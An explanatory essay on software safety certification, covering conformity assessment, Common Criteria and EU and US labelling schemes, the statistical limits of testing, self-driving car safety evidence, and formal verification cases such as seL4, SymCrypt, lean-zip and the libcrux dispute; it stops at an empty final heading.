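# Safety marks and certification for software: what can be verified, what a certificate attests, and how buyers respond

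## What a software safety mark is and how one is issued

A safety mark is a label or seal indicating that a product meets a stated safety or security standard. The UL or CE symbol on a phone charger is a familiar example. Marks for software, and for devices that run on software, are newer. The European Union has operated a security certification scheme for hardware and software, with its own mark, since February 2025. The United States is preparing a label, the Cyber Trust Mark, for internet-connected household devices such as security cameras and baby monitors.

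Every mark rests on some procedure for showing that the product meets the standard, known as conformity assessment. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term for any demonstration that a product, process, system, person or organisation fulfils specified requirements. The maker can carry out the demonstration and sign a statement, which is called self-declaration, or an independent body can examine the product and issue a written statement, which is called certification, and the two can look much the same on the box.

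### Why marks exist

Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Suppose the quality x of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and that an owner values a car at x while a buyer values it at 1.5x. Buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars have the same price p. Only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. Lowering the price does not help, because the better cars then leave the market and the average falls again. No car sells at any price, even though every sale would have left both sides better off.

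Buyers of software are in a similar position. A shopper comparing two home cameras can see the price and the picture, but not whether the software checks passwords properly. A maker who spends a year on security therefore struggles to charge for it, and has less reason to do the work. Akerlof described several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences for skilled workers. Guarantees are weak in software. The National Research Council's *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) reports participants' observation that software licences often leave out the fitness-for-purpose requirements that apply to other goods. This makes buyers more dependent on reputation and outside certification.

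Akerlof's car model fits software imperfectly because its sellers know exactly what they are selling. A software maker knows more than its customers do (how much testing it did, how many reported bugs it left open), but it usually does not know where the remaining faults are. Akerlof also noted that trade goes ahead if both sides share the same rough estimate of quality, so shared ignorance does not by itself destroy a market. A software mark can therefore give the maker a credible way to pass on what it knows, and the examination behind the mark may find faults that nobody knew about.

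### From fire insurance to Common Criteria

Safety marks began with physical hazards. Underwriters Laboratories, founded in Chicago in 1894, tested electrical goods for fire insurers. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces the certification of computer security to a 1970 report by a US Defense Department task force under Willis Ware, on protecting classified information in shared computers. The Ware Report recommended that experts acting for the agency responsible for a system should inspect and test it. Its procedures became the basis of the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, better known as the Orange Book, under which the US National Security Agency evaluated products itself. The results were mixed at best. One panellist at a National Research Council workshop recalled of C2, one of the Orange Book's grades, that "people thought that it meant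 something, but it didn't." Common Criteria, an international standard, later replaced the Orange Book and a few other schemes. Evaluators have applied it far more widely, to smart cards, firewalls and even identification schemes for household rubbish bins. It also moved testing from a government agency to commercial laboratories that the maker chooses and pays, which creates an obvious conflict of interest.

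### How a product gets its certificate

The EU scheme, EUCC, uses Common Criteria and has every link in the chain. For example, a company may want a certificate for a firewall.

Many national security and standards organisations developed the standard together, according to *On Software Certification* (Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, 2010). Under it, the maker can specify the security requirements for its own product in a document called a security target, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The standard therefore has no single fixed list of things that a firewall must do. The maker can write the target from scratch or build on a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a category of products. For some categories, EU rules prescribe the profile. The maker often has a large say in what its certificate covers, which is easy to miss from the label.

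The company then applies, and a test laboratory examines the documents and the product. A separate organisation, the certification body, uses the laboratory's evaluation to decide whether to issue the certificate. Certificates come at two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high". The level reflects how much scrutiny the product received, so a product certified at "high" is not necessarily safer than one certified at "substantial".

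Laboratories and certification bodies need accreditation, which is official approval of their competence to do the work. The Dutch Accreditation Council, for example, accredits TrustCB, one of the bodies that issue EUCC certificates. According to European Accreditation, the network of national accreditation bodies, regulators usually rely on these bodies rather than vetting every laboratory themselves. For the "high" level, the EU also requires the national cybersecurity authority to authorise both the laboratory and the certification body. One of the conditions ENISA lists is that the laboratory can judge resistance to attackers with significant skills and resources.

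Oversight continues after a product goes on sale. While an EUCC certificate is valid, the product is still monitored, and its maker must manage and disclose vulnerabilities. For goods in general, EU countries have authorities that check products already on the market and can act against those that break the rules. The EU calls this market surveillance, and *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025) sets out its legal basis, chiefly a 2019 regulation.

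The American programme divides the same jobs under different names. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) owns the programme. A lead administrator recommends standards and test procedures, and the FCC chose ioXt, a non-profit certification body, for that role in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026). Other administrators will certify individual products for the label. They must be accredited themselves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators*. The programme has not yet issued any labels. The law firm Wiley reported in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* that the required security controls and test methods were still undecided at the end of October 2026. The commissioner in charge aims to have labels on products in 2027.

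### Who vouches, and for what

The regulation behind EUCC, as published on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, permits only outside assessment. But under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, most products may carry the CE mark based on self-assessment, according to *How to obtain the CE marking*, an independent guide on cyberresilienceact.eu. The law also has routes that use outside assessment. In one, described in *The Cyber Resilience Act is rewriting the rules of digital products safety* (2025) by the law firm BCLP, an approved outside organisation, called a notified body, examines a product's design and development. The maker then declares that the units it produces match the design that passed.

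Outside assessment costs more, so schemes tend to reserve it for cases where a false claim would do real harm. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists high risk from non-compliance among the conditions that make third-party testing appropriate. A third party has no stake in the sale, but it does have a financial interest in the assessment, as NIST points out in a presentation on secure software development.

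A certificate may cover a product, a company's development process, or an organisation. A badge for ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, concerns how a company runs itself and does not mean that anyone examined its programs.

Wassyng and colleagues compare baby walkers with pacemakers to show how oddly software is certified. The US safety standard for baby walkers includes tests of the force needed to tip one over when it hits an obstacle, and of how far it resists tipping when a child leans out. A regulator will run these tests independently and is very unlikely to look into the manufacturer's development process. For a pacemaker, regulators relied on generic standards for how the manufacturer develops software. They think this is backwards, and that certifying the process can never give enough confidence in the product.

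Bender, Maibaum and colleagues (2011), in *Positioning Verification in the Context of Software/System Certification*, generalize the complaint by sorting evidence by its distance from the product. The parts of the product itself, such as its code and requirements documents, are closest. Findings about those parts, such as test results and proofs, come next. Development procedures and staff qualifications are furthest away, and Bender and colleagues argue that current standards rely too heavily on them. They would still keep some of this indirect evidence, as would participants in the National Research Council's workshop, who pointed out that some properties can't be observed directly. Keeping some of it but relying on it less seems right, because a disciplined process is a reason to expect fewer mistakes but doesn't guarantee a safe program.

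### Meeting a specification and being safe

A specification is an exact statement of what a program must and must not do. Verification is checking that the program meets its specification, by running tests, analysing the code or using mathematical proof. Bender and colleagues stress that a program can meet its specification and still be unsafe to use, most obviously because the specification is wrong. The specification may also leave out something about the program's surroundings, such as how the hardware behaves when it fails, how quickly a response has to come or what the human operators actually do.

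Baby walkers contain no software, but they show the same gap. Canada banned them, and Wassyng and colleagues recount that the product standard helped the health ministry reach that decision. The ministry could be confident that the walkers met their stated requirements, so the problem had to be the idea of a baby walker itself.

A case from banking shows how narrow a truthful certificate can be. The IBM 4758 was an add-on card in which banks kept cryptographic keys. It held the highest level of FIPS-140, a US government standard for such modules, and its hardware had layers of tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. The evaluation did not cover the IBM software that decided who could extract which keys. Murdoch and colleagues explain the attack that followed:

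- The attacker has the card generate two short, 56-bit keys and finds each one by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001.
- The software does not tie the two halves of a key together, so the attacker can join the short keys into one 112-bit key that the card accepts as strong.
- The card then exports its other keys encrypted under this one, and the attacker, who knows it, decrypts them all.

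The certificate accurately described what the laboratory had examined, but the banks' keys were still exposed. Ware's 1970 report had recommended broader certification, covering the design first, then each installation and the procedures around it, with recertification from time to time. Murdoch and colleagues classify the Orange Book, FIPS-140 and Common Criteria as certifications of designs.

In a 2010 article, the computer scientist Zhong Shao proposed using formal proof to certify software separately from its execution environment. This approach is precise because a proof settles a definite claim. Bender and colleagues replied that somebody still has to judge whether the claim is the right one, and can do so only by looking at the world in which the software will run. Their objection is hard to dismiss when buyers will read the mark as a promise of safety.

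### How software differs from a toaster

Safety marks like the one on a toaster come from certifying products where much of the danger lies in materials, wear and uneven manufacture. An inspector can test a sample from the production line and draw conclusions about the rest. A program's faults, by contrast, are in its design, so every copy has them, and the same input in the same conditions will trigger the same failure in each. Steele, in the University of Virginia thesis *Systematic Analysis of Critical Systems Certification*, concludes that certifiers cannot apply traditional statistical methods of risk assessment to software because its failures are deterministic.

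Small differences in a physical product also usually have small effects. A slightly thinner wire can safely carry slightly less current. But one wrong character in a program can disable a password check, so a version almost identical to the certified one may behave quite differently.

Certified software also faces attackers, who adapt to its defenses in a way that physical hazards, such as stairs for a baby walker, do not. Criminals study certified payment terminals in order to rob the people who use them, and the attackers' tools improve while the certificate stays the same. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that an advance in criminal capability should trigger recertification of such terminals.

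Finally, software changes after the sale. EU product rules can treat a substantially modified product as a new one, and CMS's *2022 Blue Guide* explains that whoever modifies it then takes on the duties of an original manufacturer, including a fresh conformity assessment. This is workable for a machine rebuilt once in ten years but awkward for a camera whose maker issues fixes every month. If each fix needed a new assessment, makers would have a reason to delay fixing security holes, and if none did, the certificate would soon describe a program that no customer runs. The FCC's proposed compromise for its own label, reported in *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), would make manufacturers renew each certification every three years. The agency is also considering more frequent checks after sale for baby monitors, home security cameras and products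 marketed to children.

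## What testing can establish about software

The most direct way to check a program is to run it on every input it could receive. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, estimated how small a program has to be for this to work. The test rig ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags has 2²⁷ possible inputs, about 134 million, and at that rate a 32-core machine could try them all within a day. A program that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and the same machine would need 57 million years.

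The rig spent most of its time computing the correct answers for comparison. Without this step, it could run about a million cases per second on each core, but running the two-integer program on every input would still take 18,000 years, and nobody would know whether the program's answers were right.

Programs that remember earlier events are even harder to test. An operating system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started, so a single "input" is the entire timed sequence of events from start-up to shutdown. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) think it very unlikely that any such sequence will occur twice.

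Exhaustive testing is useful in some cases. If a monitoring program must shut a machine down in a few million specific situations, a tester can try all of them to find out whether the program ever fails to do so. These tests would not show whether it sometimes shuts the machine down needlessly.

### What a run of clean tests supports

For most software, testers can only take a sample and reason statistically. Steele objected that software failures are too deterministic for this, but Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives a good answer, which is that nobody knows when the input that triggers a fault will next arrive. Failures in use are therefore unpredictable, and we can sensibly assign them a probability as long as people keep using the program in the same way.

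Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of uses, and a tester tries n uses chosen independently. The probability that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can reject any value of p that would make a clean run very unlikely, say 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the condition becomes p ≥ 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

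For example, a maker might want to promise fewer than one harmful failure in 10,000 uses. Setting 3/n equal to 1/10,000 shows that this takes 30,000 tests without a failure for 95% confidence, or 46,000 for 99%. If one test fails, the 95% figure rises to about 47,000, even if the maker leaves the fault in place. The promise is also fairly weak, because a product with a million uses a day could meet it and still have almost 100 harmful failures a day.

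This much testing takes little time for small programs. Claiming a failure rate of at most one in a million with 99% confidence takes 4.61 million tests, which Ashmore's 32-core machine could run in under eight minutes. Meeting the conditions that make the formula valid is harder.

### When the formula does not apply

The tests have to resemble real use, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs must be identical, not just similar. They give the example of software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's records of past operation will usually leave this mode out as irrelevant to ordinary use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail, even though the customer's inputs otherwise match the records.

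An insider who knew the combination could keep the software out of action almost continuously. This seriously limits security marks, because the 3/n bound applies to inputs that arrive by chance, while attackers search for inputs that cause failures. A competent attacker may start with an input that would trigger a failure in only one in a billion ordinary uses.

The tests must also be independent, so nothing from one run may influence the next. Software that resets itself after each use can meet this requirement. The Linux kernel does not, because it leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to seed its random number generator. Testers also need to notice every failure and know what else the software depends on. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS and assured assessors that the program did not use it. The assessors switched on a GPS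 jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

For these reasons they are sceptical of suppliers who simply put their operating hours into the formula. By that formula, a hundred million failure-free hours would be about three times as many as a supplier needs to claim, with 95% confidence, no more than one failure in ten million hours. But they doubt that anyone could show that an operating system's future inputs will match its past ones.

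A change to the program can also void the results. A repair may introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and past testing puts no limit on how much worse. Littlewood's conservative advice is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the clean tests since the last fix. A maker that updates its camera every month would then need 30,000 new tests every month to support its claim of one failure in 10,000. That may be practical if a computer can run the tests overnight, but not if each test takes a day in somebody's house.

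### Failure rates of one in a billion

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as aircraft controls, for which a typical target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, a tester running a single copy would wait about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, on average to see one. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce the wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Even these figures are for a test that stops at the first failure, which carries a large risk of reaching the wrong verdict.

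Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a failure-free history supports. As Littlewood recounts, they showed that a system with t₀ hours of failure-free operation has only a 50:50 chance of surviving another t₀ hours. The result follows if every failure rate is equally plausible at the outset. The chance of surviving a further t hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. A system that has run for three years without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another three without one. Reducing the chance of failure in a 10-hour flight to 10⁻⁹ requires about 10¹⁰ hours of failure-free operation, the same figure as before.

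Engineers have tried to get around this by using the history of repairs. Developers normally fix each fault they find and test again, so the time between failures tends to lengthen. *Reliability growth models* extrapolate this trend to the latest version. Butler and Finelli applied one to experimental data on six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the 10⁻⁹ target after 23 repairs, but the last of those 23 bugs would be so rare that finding it would take 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

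Testing brings diminishing returns because common faults show up early and rare ones remain. In a command and control system that Littlewood describes, twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. In IBM data from 1984, about a third of the faults in the company's large systems were so rare that each would appear only about once in 5,000 years of running. On a million machines, one such fault would appear about 200 times a year. Models that predict reliability from test results also assume that the last repair worked, which is what a certifier of safety-critical software needs to find out.

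Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output, but the failure rate of the combination can't be calculated from tests of each version alone, because the versions don't fail independently. If they did, and each of three versions failed on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about 3 × 10⁻¹² of inputs, and it would be feasible to test each version and multiply the results. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others, so a version is more likely to fail on an input where another version has failed.

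Testers also cannot measure how often versions of very reliable software fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. If the versions failed independently, joint failures would be about a thousand times rarer, but a century of testing would most likely show none in either case. Littlewood agrees that extra versions bring some improvement, but nobody, including a certifier, can tell how much.

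Systems that handle few inputs during a mission are an exception. The amount of testing needed depends on the number of inputs, so these systems may be testable much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, reaching the 10⁻⁹ target would take 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs per second, 16 months for one input per day, and 16 days for one per month. They warn that systems with less frequent inputs usually do more work on each one. Faster testing helps with protection systems that act rarely, such as those that shut down a nuclear reactor, where the target is also usually easier, but not with flight control, which needs ten or more inputs per second.

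### Combining tests with other evidence

All of these calculations treat the program as a black box. But engineers know how they designed it and have analysed its code, and ignoring that knowledge seems wasteful. With Bayesian statistics, they can use it to assign probabilities to the possible failure rates before testing, then update those probabilities based on the results.

Suppose experts are 90% sure that a program fails once in 100,000 uses, and think there is a 10% chance that it fails once in 1,000. A program with the lower failure rate would pass 3,000 tests in a row 97% of the time, and one with the higher rate only 5% of the time. If the program passes all 3,000 tests, Bayes' rule reduces the probability of the higher rate from 10% to about 0.6%, so the experts are now over 99% confident in the lower rate. Without their initial judgment, it would take 460,000 tests without a failure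 to support that confidence.

Much of this gain comes from assuming that no rate in between is possible. If half of the experts' doubt concerned a rate of one in 20,000 instead, the same 3,000 tests would leave about 5% doubt, because a program with that failure rate would usually pass too. Tests can only remove doubts about failures frequent enough to show up in them, so experts have to rely on prior judgement about rarer ones.

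It is also hard to say where the original 90% should come from. Littlewood notes that surprisingly little data exists on how reliable software from a given development process is. Such data would give only an average, and individual projects vary. DO-178B, the aviation industry's 1992 software guidelines, sets no numerical limit on software errors, on the grounds that the available methods of estimating them could not be trusted. It prescribes development procedures instead, and Littlewood finds no evidence that these are sufficient for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

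The software in the main protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was originally required to fail at most once per 10,000 demands. The experts had evidence from the development process, an unusually large analysis of the code and intensive testing, but the tests were not statistically representative of real demands. They agreed that the evidence supported only a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 demands. A review of the plant's wider safety case, the structured argument that it was safe enough to run, found that this lower reliability was good enough. Statistical testing of the software followed licensing.

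The same power station suggested a better way to combine evidence. Its protection software has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to believe it is perfect, but it has a much simpler hard-wired backup. The backup might be free of design flaws, and formal proof might help to show it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the backup has any design flaw, and assume pessimistically that a flawed backup fails whenever the main system does. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, the two together fail at most once in a million. This assumes that a flaw in the backup is unrelated to failures of the main system, which is much more plausible than assuming that two imperfect programs never fail on the same inputs. The method requires a credible argument that the chance of a flaw is only 1%. This is far easier to argue for than one failure in a million demands, though it is still partly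 a matter of judgement.

Expert judgement has a mixed record. Littlewood says that engineers made claims about civil aircraft that later service confirmed, but that equally competent engineers misjudged the Ariane 5 rocket.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have turned this into a public argument. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a single death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. This is the minimum for showing that the cars are no worse than people. More ambitious claims need much more driving, as do rarer kinds of harm:

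| What the driving should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not establish the safety of self-driving cars, measured by deaths, before they went on sale. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that crashes might be a better measure. Seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal, and about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. This is sensible as long as an unusually large share of self-driving cars' crashes aren't fatal, which the crash count alone cannot rule out.

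Others objected to treating the car as a black box. One of the researchers who reworked the problem with Bayesian methods posted *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* to a system safety mailing list in December 2025. The post argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without good grounds for confidence before it drives, and that the useful question is how much driving adds to that confidence. Even so, strong claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after safe driving still depends heavily on confidence before it.

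Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had data on 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, and reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. According to Waymo, the total had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026 and the reduction was 95%, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

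Waymo's lower crash rates could still reflect an unfair comparison. Waymo must report even trivial contact, whereas many human crashes are never reported to the police, so it raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that correction, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so they don't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive person. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

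There is also some outside evidence from a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which Waymo lists as a research partner. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is sceptical because crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. That is a good reason to distrust the exact percentage, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, which is large in both analyses.

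The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and at the 2013 national rate, 271 million miles would produce only about three deaths. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum. Kalra and Paddock were also asking about evidence before release, while Waymo's miles come from a commercial service already carrying passengers.

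The software also changes while the miles accumulate. If each release counted as a new program, as Littlewood advises for repairs to safety-critical software, Waymo's fleet would need well over a year at about 4 million miles per week to reach 275 million miles again. That rule is probably too strict for a small update, but deciding how much the old miles still count requires knowing what changed. Before each release, Waymo decides whether to approve it using a safety case that includes test results and an explanation of the system, rather than relying on crash statistics alone. It then uses the crash record to check whether its approval process is working.

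## What mathematical proof can establish about software

Tests cover only a sample of what a program might do, but a formal proof can cover every allowed input. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that nobody can build a tool that takes any program and any requirement and always reports correctly whether the program meets it. People can still prove a great deal about particular programs, and AI has recently greatly reduced the work this takes.

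### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "it never outputs a negative number". If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own text and then does the opposite of the prediction, so the prediction would be wrong.

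Now suppose that a checker for some property did exist. Take a program that runs forever on every input, and say it lacks the property (if it has it, the same argument works for the opposite property). Let A be a program that has the property. To find out whether a program P stops on an input w, write a new program Q that does two things with any input x:

1. Run P on w and throw away the result.
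2. Run A on x and output its answer.

If P stops on w, Q always reaches the second step and behaves exactly like A, so Q has the property. If P never stops on w, Q never stops either, so Q lacks the property. We could therefore use the checker's verdict on Q to determine whether P stops on w, which no algorithm can do for every program and input.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar construction for AI systems. It considers systems that each simulate some program and switch to a different goal if that program stops. No algorithm can decide for every such system whether it will keep its original goal forever.

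Rice's theorem only rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. A procedure that sometimes returns "don't know" is still possible, and so is a proof about one program. Checking a finished proof is also routine for a computer, which only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones.

One part of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, fills an array with pseudo-random numbers by generating candidates and keeping those below 3,329. It isn't obvious that this loop always ends, because the generator might keep producing candidates that are too large. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent took less than an hour to write a 1,400-line proof that it does end. The generator's output eventually repeats, and each full cycle includes some zeros, which are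 below the limit, so a few cycles are always enough to fill the array. The cycle is astronomically long, so the proof doesn't show that the loop ends soon.

### From specification to machine check

To prove SymCrypt's code correct, engineers start from a public standard that sets out what an algorithm must do. They translate it into a formal specification in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs for a computer to check. The tool Aeneas then translates the program's Rust code into Lean. The engineers state a theorem that, for every allowed input, the translated program gives the result the specification requires. A person or an AI writes the proof, and Lean's proof checker checks each step.

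Ho and colleagues illustrate this with a small function that finds the remainder of x divided by 3,329, for any whole number x below 6,658. Dividing by 3,329 is slow, so the code multiplies x by 1,290,168, divides by 2³² (which is quick on a computer) and rounds down to get the quotient. It then subtracts 3,329 times the quotient from x. For x = 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the remainder is 1,671. This works because 1,290,168 is 2³²/3,329, rounded up.

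The theorem is that the function always returns the right remainder and never crashes. Part of the proof shows that no intermediate result is negative or too large for the computer to store. The rest shows that rounding the multiplier up never changes the final quotient. The rounding adds less than 1 to the multiplier, so it adds less than 6,658/2³², or about 0.0000016, to the quotient before the code rounds it down. The exact quotient is always at least 1/3,329, or about 0.0003, below the next whole number, so the error is too small to raise it to that number. Lean completes this proof automatically. A tester could try all 6,658 inputs here, but proofs also work for functions with too many inputs to try.

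Until recently, proofs about larger programs took a great deal of skilled labour. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls everything else on a machine. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports that the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code and the proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years, while the proof took about 20. Of those 20, 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and methods that other projects could reuse.

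### A compression library that AI wrote and proved

The compression library lean-zip (2026) is a test of how much of this labour AI can take over. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, by Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, describes how it was made. A colleague of de Moura's had Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, rewrite zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data. Claude wrote a readable version in Lean, ran it against zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved theorems about it, with very little human guidance.

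The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result returns exactly the original. Claude chose the size limit because it was enough to complete the proof, not because of anything about compression. Slides from the Lean project show a later version in which the user sets the limit.

The theorem gives a strong guarantee against corrupted files, but two programs that merely copied their input would also satisfy it. It doesn't cover a malformed file from an attacker, because it applies only to files that lean-zip itself compressed. The project relied on tests for compatibility with the original zlib.

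The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, in case an AI that knew about the proofs gave up early, and then set Claude to attack the code. For about 19 hours, 16 programs fed it hostile inputs, 105.8 million in all. They found no memory faults in the verified code (memory faults are errors such as writing outside the space reserved for some data, and attackers often exploit them). They did find two faults elsewhere:

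- The Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, could reserve too little memory when a program asked for an extremely large amount. This affected every version of Lean at the time.
- The part of lean-zip that reads archive files trusted a size written in the file, so a tiny malicious archive could crash the program. Nobody had proved anything about this part.

The clean result for the verified code is probably due largely to the Lean language, which prevents most memory faults even in programs without theorems. The 105.8 million runs also don't support a 3/n bound on the failure rate, because the inputs were deliberately hostile.

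### Three places where a proof can miss a fault

A program with a valid proof can still fail in three ways. The specification may be wrong or incomplete, as when a program that only copies its input would satisfy a theorem about compression. The proof may not cover all of the code, as with lean-zip's archive reader. The trusted base, meaning the compiler, runtime, hardware and proof checker that the proof assumes to be correct, may also contain a fault.

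Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, provide the best-known evidence on unproved code. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They ran each program through several compilers and compared the results, since any difference meant that at least one compiler had a bug. They found more than 325 bugs, including many in the widely used compilers GCC and LLVM. They also tested CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its machine code does what the source code specifies. Csmith found errors in CompCert's unproved parts, such as the front end that reads the source code, but none in the proved optimisation stages, where the other compilers had many. After the developers fixed those errors, tests using six years of processor time found no further case of CompCert producing wrong code.

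The cryptographic library HACL*, which Firefox and Linux use, has 135,000 lines of generated code backed by proofs and about 1,800 lines of unproved supporting code. Bhargavan (2026) reviews the library's nine years in use in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Twice, the developers found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unproved code. Bhargavan worked on HACL* and has an interest in its reputation, but the account fits the CompCert results.

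Specifications can also leave out whole kinds of behaviour. Ho and colleagues prove that SymCrypt computes the right answers, but not that it takes the same time whatever the secret key is. An attacker who can measure small timing differences may be able to work out the key, so Microsoft checks for such leaks separately by testing.

### The dispute over libcrux

Bhargavan wrote the review during a public dispute about his company, Cryspen. Cryspen makes libcrux, a cryptographic library that Signal, Firefox and OpenSSH use. In February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi of the security firm Symbolic Software published several vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, and accused Cryspen of promising more than its proofs delivered.

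Bhargavan replied that proofs had never covered all of libcrux, and that its repository documented which modules had them. He acknowledged two recent bugs, both in unverified code, and wrote that so far "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He also announced clearer documentation.

Symbolic Software answered with three errors from the verified part. Two were in the specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers. One formula contained a wrong constant, apparently copied from the formula above it, and another left out a step. The third error was in a proof, which contained a false statement about the size of some numbers. Symbolic Software also found that libcrux's build system by default accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, while Cryspen's documentation listed some of the affected modules as fully verified.

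The two sides were partly using "verified code" to mean different things. By Symbolic Software's own account, the program was correct in both places where the specification was wrong, so the errors did not put any user's data at risk. But a correct program cannot match a wrong specification, and a completed proof would have exposed the mismatch, so nobody can have completed a proof for those parts. The missing proof seems to me a more serious problem than the two wrong formulas for anyone relying on the word "verified".

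*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) later raised the count to thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unproved code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in Signal. The paper found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, and attributes the difference between the projects to how they manage such failures, through documentation, clear statements of scope and automatic proof checks. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) extended the criticism to Hax, the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code for proof. Cryspen has accepted some of the criticism of how it disclosed the problems. Bhargavan told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories," as quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides firmly with Kobeissi.

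### Faults in the proof checker

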